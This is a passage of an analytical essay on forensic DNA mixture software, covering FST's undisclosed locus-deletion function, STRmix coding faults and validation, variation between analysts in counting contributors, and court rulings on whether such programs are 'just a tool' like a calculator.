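The New York laboratory put FST into use in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately, and brought it back in June with an extra function. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) describes the function. At each locus, it added up the population frequencies of all the alleles in the sample. If the total reached 97% in any of four population groups, the function deleted that locus from the calculation. The totals had sometimes exceeded 100%, which should be impossible. This happened partly because the program gave very rare alleles a minimum frequency. The program did not show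 the analyst when it had deleted a locus.

The laboratory also did not tell the state commission that had approved FST. The laboratory's assistant director later swore that this had been unnecessary because the change "did not affect the methodology of the program". The defence expert Nathan Adams found the function in 2016. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* credits him with the first review of the code. A judge made the code public the next year, as Route Fifty reported in *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017).

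Deleting a locus helps a suspect if the locus was evidence against him and harms him if it was evidence in his favour. To measure the effect, Matthews and colleagues ran FST with the function on and off, using the 439 mixtures of known composition from the laboratory's own validation study. The function deleted at least one locus in 104 of them. The verbal description of the evidence changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with true contributors. The researchers then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 non-contributors and concluded that the function skewed results towards including innocent people.

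Their table of the 28,000 comparisons with non-contributors is less clear-cut than that conclusion. A non-contributor got a ratio above 1 in 23 comparisons with the function on and 23 with it off. But more of these false inclusions reached at least "moderate support" on the laboratory's scale with the function on (nine) than with it off (five). The researchers were not neutral, since Adams was one of them and two others worked for organisations that defend poor people, but the laboratory had not disclosed the function until someone from the defence side found it.

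The change therefore had a modest effect on results, but it is still a serious problem for the calculator comparison, because the analysts did not know which calculation the program was doing. Anyone who worked an affected sample by hand from the published method would have got a different answer and could have discovered the change. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory compared the old and new versions on twelve samples in 2011, two of which lost a locus, and on four more in 2013, none of which did. Sixteen samples were not many for a program that the laboratory used in about 1,350 investigations.

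### Coding faults in STRmix

STRmix's developer lists fifteen faults that affected the likelihood ratio. The first supports the "just a tool" argument because an outside laboratory found it by repeating calculations by hand. The fault was in a formula that allows for shared ancestry, which makes a person slightly more likely to have an allele if someone else in the population has it. The developer told users in a notice that the program had been counting the suspect's alleles twice in certain cases. The effect was tiny, and no laboratory had to reissue a report.

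Queensland Health, a state health department in Australia, reported the next fault on the list to the developers in December 2014. This fault was harder to see. It affected only mixtures interpreted as coming from three or four people, one of them already known to be present, and only if an unknown contributor could have had the same profile as that known person. The developers had thought this combination unlikely and had not tested it.

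They issued a corrected version within a week. STRmix (2016) reported that Forensic Science SA, one of the organisations behind the program, then checked about 17,000 calculations. It found 15 that met the conditions and moved in the defendant's favour when recalculated, all but one by less than a factor of ten. It reissued five statements containing six ratios. One ratio fell from about 13 million to 500,000 and another from 2 to 1, although some of the change may have been ordinary variation between runs. The developers wrote, "We do not claim that the code is error free", but argued that so many people had checked it that any remaining errors were probably very small and in rarely run code.

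In June 2017 the developers corrected three more faults. One arose when the prosecution's hypothesis named several people and more than one of them had alleles missing at the same locus. STRmix (2017) recalculated 85 faint mixtures and got a different ratio in 40, again by less than a factor of ten in all but one, where the ratio fell from 114 to 0.2. The developers had chosen the conditions to make the difference as large as possible, so this is not a typical result. But the sample was a test mixture to which the people named in the hypothesis had contributed, so the correction changed the ratio from supporting a true hypothesis to counting against it. An analyst who judged the software by whether its answer made sense would have kept the faulty version.

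Calculators can have bugs too, so it would be unfair to say that STRmix is unlike a calculator because it has had them. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. STRmix's developer, to its credit, publishes a list of the program's bugs, but an error in its results is harder to notice. Anyone could confirm the Pentium's error with pencil and paper, whereas a likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture that is ten times too high looks like any other ratio.

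An attentive analyst could have caught some of the other faults on the list. One sometimes changed a population setting without warning, but the report printed the value the program had used. Another arose when a search ran for more than 2,147,483,647 steps, the largest number the program could store. A person doing one step per second would need 68 years to do that many. STRmix notes that the program usually stopped with an error message, and that when it didn't, the diagnostic figures should have revealed the problem. In those cases, checking the output was far more useful than being able to redo the calculation.

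### Two programs and one plastic bag

A program without bugs can also give a different answer from its rival. William Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, wrote the case study, mentioned earlier, in which STRmix and TrueAllele both produced results that favoured excluding the defendant but differed enormously in strength. He repeats the figures in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023), an angry answer to TrueAllele's inventor. The sample came from a plastic bag of drugs, and because both results helped the defendant, the prosecution tried to keep the DNA evidence out of court. The judge never ruled on that. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and the man pleaded guilty to a lesser one.

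Although they are rivals, the two developers explain the gap in the same way. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023) reply from the STRmix side in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* that the programs had received different data. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) give the numbers in *Commentary on: Thompson WC*. The laboratory used only peaks at least 40 units high for STRmix, which left 24 peaks at 14 loci, while TrueAllele used 210 peaks at 21 loci. Each side then ran STRmix again with other minimum heights.

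| Program and minimum peak height | Peaks used | Factor favouring non-contribution | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 units | 11 | 3.35 | Perlin and colleagues |
| STRmix, 40 units (the actual case) | 24 | 24 | Thompson |
| STRmix, 25 units | not stated | 125,000 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| STRmix, 20 units | 38 | 30.5 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| STRmix, 10 units | 54 | 4.8 million | Perlin and colleagues |
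| TrueAllele | 210 | 1.2 million to 16.7 million | Thompson |

(At one point Kalafut and colleagues give the ratio from the case as 0.11, a factor of about 9 rather than 24. One may be the program's best estimate and the other its lower bound.)

The reruns are good evidence that the data explain most of the gap, because STRmix's figure falls within TrueAllele's range when the minimum is 10 units. But the analyst didn't choose the difference in data, as someone typing different numbers into two calculators would. TrueAllele works without a minimum height, and the laboratory had set its minimum of 40 units long before, when it tested its instrument. Kalafut and colleagues themselves object to calling that figure the analyst's decision. The programs also differ from calculators, which should all give the same product for the same numbers. Kalafut and colleagues write that it "barely needs proof"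 that different models give different outputs, and Perlin and colleagues agree that different models can lead to different answers.

The two sides disagree about whether very faint peaks are DNA or noise. Neither accuses the other's program of bad arithmetic, so redoing the sums by hand would not settle which figure to believe. Kalafut and colleagues examined the graph, as an expert can without a program. They counted eleven possible alleles between 25 and 40 units, four matching the defendant and seven not. They judged that the sample supported excluding him and that nobody had really needed a ratio.

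So an expert could check the direction of this result by eye, but not its size, and the size could matter. Suppose the rest of the evidence had made it fifty times more likely than not that the man's DNA was on the bag. A result that favoured him by a factor of 24 would still leave it about twice as likely as not, while a factor of 1.2 million would put the odds against it at about 24,000 to 1.

### Trusting a result that nobody has worked by hand

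Thompson recommended that analysts rerun such samples with several minimum heights and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues replied that this would leave the analyst with a handful of ratios and no way to tell which was best, since nobody knows the truth in a real case. They borrowed an analogy from Charles Berger. When two weather forecasters disagree, we learn only that forecasts can differ, but we can tell which one to trust if we know that one was right on 90% of the last thousand days and the other on 50%.

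There is a strong case that an expert can rely on a calculation without being able to redo it. A doctor can't work out a patient's blood sugar by hand, but she can trust a meter that has done well on samples with known sugar levels. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke, 2022), which tested the program on more than 280 DNA mixtures, observes that with several contributors and missing alleles "interpretation by hand becomes unreliable". If the program is more reliable than the person, the person's answer is a poor standard for judging it. Manual interpretation can still be a useful check on easier samples, and *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* lists agreement with it among the things that studies of STRmix have tested.

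There has been a lot of this testing. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes a study in which 31 laboratories tested STRmix on 2,825 mixtures and found consistent performance across equipment and mixture ratios. Four critics called that study a "valuable first step" and proposed further experiments, according to *Response to: Commentary on: Bright et al. (2018)* (2020). Perlin and colleagues count eight peer-reviewed validation studies of TrueAllele since 2009.

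Validation can test the size of a ratio as well as its direction, at least across many samples. If the probabilities behind a likelihood ratio are right, its average among non-contributors is exactly 1. To see this, multiply each possible ratio by how often it would occur under H2, and add up the results:

Σ P(E | H2) × P(E | H1) / P(E | H2) = Σ P(E | H1) = 1

At most one non-contributor in a thousand can get a ratio of 1,000 or more, because otherwise their average ratio would be above 1. A laboratory can check this with mixtures of known origin, but the check gets much harder for the enormous ratios that juries often hear. Butler and colleagues quote STRmix's developers as saying that testing a ratio of one billion takes either more than a billion comparisons or special sampling methods.

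Passing such a test doesn't show that the code does what its users believe. In FST's 28,000 comparisons involving people who had not contributed DNA, at most 28 should have produced a ratio of 1,000 or more. Only one did, whether the undisclosed function was on or off. FST passed both times, and the test did not reveal that the function existed.

Validation also applies only to the version tested and to samples like those used in the test. The laboratory had validated FST before it added the function. Butler and colleagues stress that even with good validation, nobody can determine how accurate the ratio is in a particular case. A laboratory can only look at how the program performed on similar samples, so it needs to establish which kinds of sample the program performs poorly on.

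Laboratories do not always do this. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five public validation reports with the American standard for such studies. All five could count as compliant, but none restricted how the laboratory uses the software in light of its failures, as the standard's drafters had wanted. The reports also left out details that an outsider would need to verify their claims. Five reports are a small sample, and two of the researchers had worked on the critical study of FST. The paper's explanation is still persuasive because it traces the problem to the wording of the standard, which often requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" something.

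Years of casework cannot fill the gap either, because in a real case nobody can compare the ratio with a known answer. Jin and colleagues cite an announcement by STRmix's creators that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases, which is impressive only as a measure of adoption.

An analyst may therefore have good reason to trust a ratio she could never work out herself, because other people have tested the program on samples like hers. A lawyer deciding whether to believe the ratio would do better to ask her which version of the program they tested, and on what samples, than whether she could have done the calculation by hand.

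## What the analyst still decides and checks

The second premise of the "just a tool" argument is that the expert chooses the inputs and can reject the output. DNA analysts do choose the inputs, and their choices can change a likelihood ratio by a factor of hundreds, or determine whether there is a ratio at all. It is less clear that they can tell when to reject the output.

### What a laboratory manual leaves open

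The 2026 manual of North Carolina's Forensic Biology Section sets out the choices an analyst makes when using STRmix. It specifies a number for some and leaves others to the analyst's judgement.

| Choice, in order | What the manual fixes | What the analyst judges |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sample fit to interpret? | At least five alleles over three loci, and no more than four contributors | Whether the data are good enough in other ways |
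| Which peaks are real? | Minimum heights of 60 to 100 units, depending on the dye | Which of the taller peaks are artefacts to delete |
| How many contributors? | The smallest number that explains the data | What the peak heights, stutter and very faint peaks suggest |
| Which loci to use? | No locus where someone seems to have three alleles | Whether to leave out any others |
| Which hypotheses? | A ratio for anyone she cannot exclude | Which pair is "most reasonable", and whose DNA to assume is present |
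| Run it again? | Written approval for longer runs | Whether the output looks wrong, and why |
| What to report? | Inclusion above 1,000, exclusion below 1/1,000, inconclusive in between | Very little |

To set the number of contributors, the analyst starts with the locus that has the most peaks. Each person has at most two alleles there, so five peaks need at least three people. She then looks for signs that she has missed someone. For example, a peak twice as high as its neighbours may be two people's copies of the same allele. According to the manual, nobody ever knows the true number in a real case.

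The analyst makes most of her judgements before the run. Afterwards, she mainly follows the manual's rules for turning the program's figures into conclusions. In a four-person mixture, for instance, she needs written approval to compare a suspect with any contributor who, by STRmix's estimate, left 10% of the DNA or less. The laboratory would report a ratio of 1,100 as an inclusion, but would report a ratio of 900 as inconclusive and leave out the number, although the two are almost equally strong evidence.

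### How often analysts disagree

*Variation in Assessments of Suitability and Number of Contributors for DNA Mixtures* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2023) examined how much the early choices vary. The researchers made 29 mixtures, each with DNA from two to six people, and sent the data files to 134 analysts at 67 laboratories, who returned 2,272 assessments. The analysts had to follow their laboratories' normal procedures. The main results count each laboratory equally and leave out answers from analysts whose usual equipment settings differed from those in the test.

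Two laboratories given the same mixture agreed on whether it was fit to interpret only 66% of the time. None of the 29 mixtures got a unanimous answer, and between 19% and 38% of laboratories rejected even the two-person ones. The laboratories disagreed mostly because their policies differed, not because they made errors. Of 86 laboratories that answered a questionnaire, 50 set their limit at four contributors, 12 at three and 12 at five. The same swab could therefore produce a ratio at one laboratory and no result at another.

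The number of contributors, unlike fitness, has a right answer, at least in a test. Hicklin and colleagues count 79% of the answers as correct, which is a little generous. About 60% gave exactly the right number, and 19% gave a range that included it. An analyst who answered "at least two" would have been correct for every mixture in the study. About a quarter of the answers that gave a single number were wrong, nearly always by one person. They tended to be too high for small mixtures and too low for large ones.

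A single misleading peak could produce a wrong answer. One version of a two-person mixture had unusually tall stutter at one locus, and 73% of the answers for that mixture that relied mainly on that locus were wrong.

The study also suggests that a colleague who has learned the same rules is a weak check on the count. When one laboratory got the count wrong, another laboratory was wrong about the same mixture 31% of the time, compared with 21% for answers in general. When one analyst got it wrong, a second analyst at the same laboratory was also wrong 64% of the time. The 64% figure is rough, because only 19 laboratories supplied more than one answer per mixture.

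### What the choice does to the ratio

According to the North Carolina manual, a wrong count of contributors usually affects only those who left the least DNA. In general, assuming too many contributors makes it easier to include someone who left no DNA, and assuming too few makes it easier to exclude someone who did.

*STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation* (Bright, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports results from 174 participants who used the program to interpret the same two mixtures. For the mixture with plenty of DNA, the ratios ran from 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^29, and a factor of ten hardly matters at that size. For the weak mixture, they ran from 20,000 to 8 million, and five participants either excluded the person or called the comparison inconclusive. If we again assume that 10,000 other people could have left the DNA and that there is no other evidence, a ratio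 of 20,000 makes it about 67% likely that the suspect contributed, while a ratio of 8 million makes it 99.9% likely.

The largest source of difference was the number of contributors analysts assumed, followed by their decisions to leave out some loci. How laboratories processed the peaks and the randomness of the program's search mattered less. The variation therefore came mainly from analysts' choices, which supports the second premise as far as inputs go.

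Bright and colleagues, who include STRmix's developers, regard the differences as almost always minor or in the defendant's favour. They point out that many analysts deliberately understate the evidence, and that laboratories could agree perfectly by reporting a ratio of 1 every time, which would be useless. This is a fair defence of the spread as a whole, but it is less help to a juror, who hears one laboratory's figure and cannot tell whether a more cautious analyst would have reported 20,000 or no number at all.

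In an earlier STRmix exercise, 20 participants interpreted samples from real cases. For one sample, eleven assumed two contributors, seven assumed three, and two did not go ahead. Results varied far more in an exercise with another program, LRmix. According to *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, the likelihood ratios for one mixture ranged from 2,600 to 3.2 × 10^14, mainly because of human decisions. But that test was deliberately difficult. Bright and colleagues report that the organisers chose people with alleles that differed by a single letter and altered the graph in Photoshop. Only 44% of the laboratories said they had validated their method to international requirements.

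These exercises measure agreement, but a laboratory can disagree with the others and still be right about whose DNA is in the sample. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-laboratory Variation in Interpretations, Comparisons, and Statistical Analyses of DNA Mixtures*, therefore examined final conclusions, using 765 responses about eight mixtures from 106 participants at 52 laboratories. Each participant received a mixture with the profile of a "person of interest", who either had or had not contributed to it.

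Wrong exclusions were much more common when the person had left less than 8% of the DNA. Most wrong inclusions involved one mixture and one person, a sibling of an actual contributor. Most errors of both kinds occurred alongside a wrong number of contributors, but that doesn't prove the wrong number caused them, since a confusing sample makes everything harder. No ratio gave very strong support for including someone who was absent. This is reassuring, but the test was fairly small because only an eighth of the participants received each version with an absent person.

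A large body of routine proficiency tests also shows very few errors. Bille, Coble and colleagues (2022), in *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation*, quote a count of 80 wrong exclusions and 18 wrong inclusions in 110,408 possible responses, fewer than one in a thousand. That total is the number of participants multiplied by the comparisons open to them, so it includes any they left blank or called inconclusive. Even so, the arguments over contributor numbers are not evidence that laboratories often name the wrong person. The problems are concentrated in faint samples and samples with many contributors.

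### Five people or six

A federal gun case in California depended on one such sample. In January 2020, police in San Diego stopped a car carrying Francisco Ortiz, a woman named Jasmine Canchola, her mother and her mother's friend. They found a handgun, which the police laboratory swabbed. According to the ruling on FindLaw, *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz*, the analyst, Adam Dutra, decided that the mixture came from five people. STRmix then gave a ratio of 542 million in favour of Ortiz having contributed.

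The laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors and had never tried it on six. If Dutra had counted six, the sample would have been unsuitable for comparison under the laboratory's manual, and there would have been no ratio. He called the count a matter of "professional judgment and expertise" and testified that he could not say for certain that the sample wasn't a six-person mixture.

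The defence expert, Dan Krane, saw twelve peaks at several loci, which would require at least six people. Dutra, looking at the same graph, thought that two of the twelve were false, one being stutter and the other "pull-up", where the glow of one dye leaks into the reading for another. STRmix could not have settled the disagreement, because the number of people has to be entered before the program can run.

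Neither expert had allowed for the mother and daughter in the car. Nobody had told Dutra who the passengers were, and he assumed four unknown, unrelated people. But a mother and daughter share at least one allele at every locus, so together they normally show no more than three different alleles at each. Five people including the pair can therefore show at most 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9. If both women's DNA was on the gun, even the ten peaks that Dutra accepted would mean at least six contributors. Laboratories have good reason to shield analysts from details that might bias them, but this one was relevant to the count.

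Judge Gonzalo Curiel excluded the DNA evidence in June 2024. He relied on the peaks, the possible relatives and the small amount of DNA, which repeated testing had reduced further. He also relied on studies of how often analysts undercount, which made a weaker case for six contributors than the details of the swab did. In one study, analysts had undercounted 64% of 182 five-person samples and all 65 six-person samples. The judge took such figures to suggest "overwhelmingly" that Dutra had undercounted too. But analysts in that study correctly called about 66 samples five-person mixtures. Even if they had also called all 65 six-person samples five-person mixtures, only about half of their five-person calls would have been wrong (setting aside any four-person samples that they overcounted).

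The prosecution also argued that the number of people hardly mattered, because counting too few tends to make STRmix's results more cautious. The laboratory's own tests gave this some support. When it undercounted the people in five-person mixtures, the highest ratio for someone whose DNA wasn't in the mixture was 539, about a millionth of the figure for Ortiz. The judge replied that the laboratory had not tried, in any of those tests, to analyse six people's DNA correctly and compare the result. He added that if the number made no difference, the laboratory could run six-person samples as five-person ones, which it refuses to do.

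The ruling shows how much depended on Dutra's count. By choosing five, he also decided that the laboratory's validation covered the sample, and no one could tell from the ratio whether it did. The ruling does not show that the ratio of 542 million was wrong or that Ortiz's DNA was absent.

A disputed count does not always lead judges to exclude the evidence. In *People v Chartelain*, a New York gun case, the judge left the matter to cross-examination (Gopee, 2025). The laboratory had counted three people on one part of the gun and five or more on two other parts. The defence cited the laboratory's own error rates of 17% for three-person mixtures, 46% for four and 87% for five. The judge accepted that a wrong count could affect the result, but found no sign of a specific mistake in that case.

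### Averaging over the number of contributors

If analysts cannot be sure of the number, the program can consider more than one. STRmix has a setting for this, called varNoC (for "variable number of contributors"). It adds up the probability of the evidence for each number n in a range, weighted by how likely that number was beforehand:

LR = Σ P(E | H1, n) × P(n) / Σ P(E | H2, n) × P(n)

Suppose an analyst cannot decide between three people and four, and treats them as equally likely. On some convenient scale, the probability of the evidence under H1 is 8 with three people and 1 with four. Under H2, it is 0.001 with three and 0.002 with four. She would report a ratio of 8 / 0.001 = 8,000 if she chose three, and 1 / 0.002 = 500 if she chose four. Combining them gives (8 + 1) / (0.001 + 0.002) = 3,000. The combined ratio always falls between the separate ratios, and she no longer has to choose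 one number of people.

*Performance of a method for weighting a range* reports that the method gave highly reproducible results and could handle profiles that were ambiguous under the usual ways of counting contributors. Bright and colleagues mention a simpler alternative, which is to run the analysis with every reasonable number of contributors and report the range of likelihood ratios or the lowest one. In the questionnaire by Hicklin and colleagues, 60 of 86 laboratories allowed analysts to evaluate a mixture under more than one number of contributors.

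These methods are a good answer to the complaint that the result depends on one person's guess, but somebody still has to choose the range. North Carolina permits varNoC only rarely, after the analyst has consulted the technical leader, and the range may not go above four. Using varNoC would not have solved the problem in the Ortiz case, because a range of five to six would have included a number the laboratory had never tested.

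Averaging also makes the second premise harder to defend. People who call STRmix a tool often cite the number of contributors as a decision the analyst makes. If the program averages over the possible numbers instead, the likelihood ratio may well be more reliable, but the analyst has chosen fewer of its inputs.

### What checking the output involves

When STRmix finishes, it prints diagnostic figures along with the ratio and the genotype weights. The North Carolina manual directs analysts to look at these in particular:

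- The Gelman–Rubin figure compares the program's separate random searches. It should be below 1.2. A higher value means that the searches may not have settled on the same explanations.
- The log-likelihood measures how well the program has managed to describe the peaks. It should be above 0, and higher is better.
- The allele and stutter variances show how far the peak heights had to stray from what the model expects. A marked increase suggests a poor sample or a wrong number of contributors.

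These figures can expose faults, such as an artefact that the analyst forgot to delete or a search that stopped too soon. But they come from the same program and rest on the same assumptions as the ratio. Good figures mean that the program found an explanation that fits the peaks, given the analyst's inputs, but a wrong explanation can also fit. Bright and colleagues mention a four-person mixture that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology designed to look like a two-person one. They consider it unrepresentative of casework, but it shows that a sample can look ordinary even when half of its contributors are hidden.

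The analyst has to judge whether the results are "intuitive", in the manual's word. She compares the program's mixture proportions and genotypes with the graph, and checks that the program has not matched two different people to the same contributor.

This check is most useful with a clear mixture. If one person left most of the DNA, the analyst can write down that person's alleles before running STRmix, and she has a reason to object if the software returns different ones.

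The analyst has much less information to work with when the sample is a faint mixture of four people. According to the manual, the contributors' possible genotypes will overlap more as the amount of DNA falls. She may exclude a person by eye only if every contributor fit for comparison has a single possible genotype at three or more loci, and a genotype with a weight above 99% at the rest. For anything less clear, she needs STRmix's ratio. In effect, the laboratory trusts her unaided comparison only when the answer is nearly obvious, and she has to check the program's work on all the other samples.

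The analyst's reading of a difficult sample may also come partly from the program. According to the manual, STRmix's results may be a reason to reconsider the number of contributors and run the sample again with one more or one fewer. Of the 86 laboratories in the questionnaire, 74 required analysts to record the number of contributors before comparing the sample with a suspect, but 38 of those let them change it afterwards. In 46 of all the laboratories, analysts could change it after seeing the statistics. Changing the number is sensible when the output exposes a miscount, but the resulting agreement between analyst and program is poor evidence that either is right. The same is true when she re-runs the program until its results match her reading.

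Analysts do control the inputs, but that doesn't show that anyone has checked the output. Someone who fills in a tax return using software chooses every entry, but may still not know whether the software has calculated the right amount of tax.

The analyst could also compare the output with that of a second program. Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, suggest this as an extra diagnostic, especially for samples with little DNA or a minor contributor. If the two ratios differed widely, she would have reason to think the result depends heavily on the choice of program, but she still wouldn't know which figure to believe. And if she gave both programs the same wrong number of contributors, their results might agree and both be wrong.

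## How courts have described DNA software

When a laboratory reports a likelihood ratio in a criminal case, a judge may have to decide whether the jury can hear it and whom the defence can question about it. Lawyers have tried to win both arguments through how they describe the software. If it is only a calculator, it seems to need no special scrutiny and the analyst seems to be the right person to question, but if it is more than that, someone may need to examine the program itself.

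Before a trial, a judge can hold an admissibility hearing, where experts testify about whether a scientific method is sound enough for a jury. New York judges apply the Frye test, named after a 1923 case, and ask whether scientists in the field generally accept the method as reliable. Federal judges apply the Daubert test, which dates from 1993, and consider whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and how widely scientists accept it. A New York judge usually holds a Frye hearing only if the method is new, so the need for a hearing can depend on whether a program is a new method or a quicker way of carrying out an old one.

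### A quicker way of doing old work

In *People v Carter*, Judge Schwartz (2016) decided that FST was only a quicker way of doing old work. Prosecutors accused Donsha Carter of shooting a man four times in Queens. A video showed the gunman in a sweatshirt, which the police later found. FST gave a ratio of 5,640 in favour of Carter having contributed to the DNA on the sweatshirt. His lawyer asked the judge to exclude that result or at least hold a Frye hearing.

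Schwartz refused, writing that forensic scientists had known how to analyse complex mixtures before such programs existed but could not do it in practice without a computer. He described FST as "merely" the New York laboratory's way of making the analysis feasible. This is close to the first premise of the "just a tool" argument, and it mattered here because a method that wasn't new didn't need a hearing.

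It is doubtful that scientists "knew how" to interpret complex mixtures reliably, since laboratories' results varied widely when they did it by eye. Schwartz also acknowledged that FST's assumptions about drop-in and drop-out made it different from other programs. He left those assumptions to cross-examination, so the most disputed part of the program went to the jury without a hearing.

His second reason was that he thought scientists accepted FST, even if it was new. He had read parts of the testimony from an earlier hearing and doubted the independence of the defence experts, three of whom had ties to the same university. It also bothered him that defence lawyers attacked FST in some cases and relied on it in others. He might therefore have reached the same outcome even if he had never called the program a way of computerising existing work.

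Carter's lawyer had asked for the source code too. Schwartz replied that defence scientists at earlier hearings had described FST's shortcomings without it. But none of those scientists knew about the function that silently deleted loci, which Adams later found in the code.

### A calculator with disputed numbers inside

The earlier hearing had reached the opposite result. In *People v Collins*, Judge Dwyer (2015) considered FST results against two men. Prosecutors accused one of them, Jaquan Collins, of shooting at a man from a bicycle. FST gave ratios of 972,000 and 19.4 for the DNA on the bicycle's handlebars.

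The opinion compares FST to "a simple calculator", but that was the prosecution's position, which the defence did not dispute. Nobody at the hearing doubted that the program multiplied correctly. Dwyer observed that many judges had looked no further than this and had found nothing new to examine. He thought this was unfair to the defence, whose real complaint was about the numbers the laboratory had built into the program.

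To set the drop-out and drop-in rates, the laboratory had made mixtures from known people's DNA and counted how often alleles disappeared or extra ones appeared. It adjusted some of the counts to fit the pattern it expected, then lowered them by one standard deviation to be cautious. At two loci, it used computer simulations instead of counting. The rates also depended on the amount of DNA in the sample, which the laboratory could measure only to within about 30%. The test mixtures were pristine, so they did not reflect the way crime-scene DNA decays.

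An example shows how much such a rate can matter. Suppose a sample from one person shows a single allele, A, which makes up 10% of the copies in the population. The suspect has A and B, so if he left the sample, his B must have dropped out. The chance that any one copy of an allele drops out is d, and the example ignores drop-in.

Under H1, A appears and B does not, which has probability (1 − d)d. Under H2, a stranger might have two copies of A (probability 0.01), at least one of which appears. Or he might have one A and some other allele (probability 0.18), and the other allele drops out. So

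LR = d(1 − d) / [0.01(1 − d²) + 0.18d(1 − d)] = d / (0.01 + 0.19d)

If d is 1%, the ratio is 0.84, which slightly favours the suspect. If d is 5%, it is about 2.6, and if d is 30%, it is about 4.5. Anyone can do this sum on a calculator, but the choice of d determines which side the evidence helps.

Dwyer was also concerned that only the laboratory could run FST. The defence could not find out what the ratio would be with a different number of contributors, or if the alternative suspect were the defendant's brother. He did not think cross-examination would fix this. If a lawyer asked what the result would be with three contributors rather than two, the analyst could answer that there were two and that nobody knew the result for three. Schwartz later suggested that a defence expert could use another program. That might provide a useful second opinion, but it would not show how FST's result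 depended on the assumed number of contributors.

Dwyer concluded that scientists did not generally accept FST, and he excluded its results. He did not object to likelihood ratios and said that other programs might well meet that standard.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered FST five years later in a case where the evidence was DNA on a gun. A prosecution expert had called FST a "calculator", and prosecutors had described it as performing "calculations that could not be done by hand in a human time frame". After further testing, the ratio for the gun's handle rose from 4.13 million to 125 million.

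Writing for four of the seven judges in *People v Williams*, Judge Fahey (2020) accepted that FST would probably be admissible without a hearing if the only question was whether scientists accepted its formulas. But the New York laboratory was the program's only developer and only user, which he called "an invitation to bias". He concluded that the trial judge should have held a hearing because outsiders had been unable to examine the program.

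The other three judges concurred in the result, in an opinion by Chief Judge DiFiore. They agreed that the case needed a hearing but thought the majority had been unfair to the laboratory. DiFiore was more concerned about the sample, because one swab had yielded only 17.2 picograms of DNA and the laboratory's validation seemed to go no lower than 25 picograms. Publishing the program would not have resolved this narrower objection.

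All seven judges upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming, including Williams's admission at trial that he fired the gun. The ruling still affected later cases. In *People v Burrus*, a New York case involving a 19-picogram sample, the prosecution agreed to a hearing on FST that ran from February to November 2022.

Federal judges were more willing to accept the program. In *United States v. Jones*, also in 2020, an appeals court found that FST was generally accepted even though only one laboratory had ever used it, a fact that counted heavily against the program in another court.

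### Software as a correction to human judgement

The argument for STRmix in *United States v. Gissantaner* was quite different from the calculator argument. Police in Michigan had found a pistol in Daniel Gissantaner's house, in a locked chest that belonged to a housemate, who had the only key. As a convicted felon, Gissantaner faced at least fifteen years in prison if he had possessed the gun. STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million in favour of his DNA being on it, but estimated that he had left only 7% of the DNA, which amounted to eight or nine cells' worth.

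In *United States of America v. Daniel Gissantaner* (2019), Judge Janet Neff of the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan excluded a DNA result produced by the STRmix software. She wrote that the case rested "fundamentally, if not entirely" on the DNA evidence. The two experts she appointed both thought STRmix reliable in general but disagreed about this sample. Neff described such software as a "purported advancement" that had become the "anointed 'crown jewel'" of DNA analysis.

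In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the trial judge's decision. She had wanted better testing by people independent of the developers, but Judge Sutton replied that the legal question was mainly whether the program could be tested, and many people had tested it. She had also discounted studies that the developers wrote. Sutton thought that peer review was normally enough, and noted that at least two studies came from outsiders.

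Neff had also pointed to controversy among computer scientists. Sutton answered that acceptance didn't have to be unanimous. More than 45 laboratories used STRmix, and other judges had found it generally accepted, including the judge in *United States v. Lewis* (2020). He added that one of Neff's two experts, Dan Krane, was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's expert. Krane was also the defence expert in the Ortiz case.

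Neff and Sutton disagreed most about the small amount of DNA. Neff was not satisfied that the Michigan laboratory had validated STRmix on samples like this one. Sutton found that the laboratory had tested a mixture with a contributor as low as 4% and another with a contributor of only 26 picograms, about half of Gissantaner's 49. The prosecution had offered more data, but Neff declined it. That refusal was a strong reason to reverse, since a court should probably look at available test results before excluding evidence for lack of them.

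Two of Sutton's other arguments were weaker. In one, he thought it odd to trust STRmix's estimate that Gissantaner had left 7% of the DNA and then doubt the program's results for contributors at 7%. But the program could estimate a small share correctly and still be unreliable at identifying who left it.

He also relied on a study in which STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of about 300,000 people who had not contributed to the DNA sample. The other 2,700 or so got a ratio pointing towards inclusion, though usually a low one. The study is good evidence that large false ratios are rare, but it is far too small to check a ratio of 49 million directly.

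Sutton valued the software because it differed from a human analyst. He wrote that people reading a mixture by eye may be influenced by what they know about the suspect, whereas STRmix is not given information about the rest of the case. On this view, the program is useful because it takes over part of the judgement, contrary to the "just a tool" argument that it leaves that judgement unchanged.

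Sutton also warned that most judges and jurors would not understand the software, so experts would have to explain it. His concern was justified, because Dwyer and Fahey both stated versions of the prosecutor's fallacy. Dwyer described the numerator of the likelihood ratio as the chance that the prosecution's hypothesis was true, and Fahey wrote that it was millions of times more likely that Williams's DNA was on the gun. Dwyer also expected a ratio of 19.6 to be "highly persuasive", but it would raise a 5% probability to only about 51%.

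### Checking the code as well as the formulas

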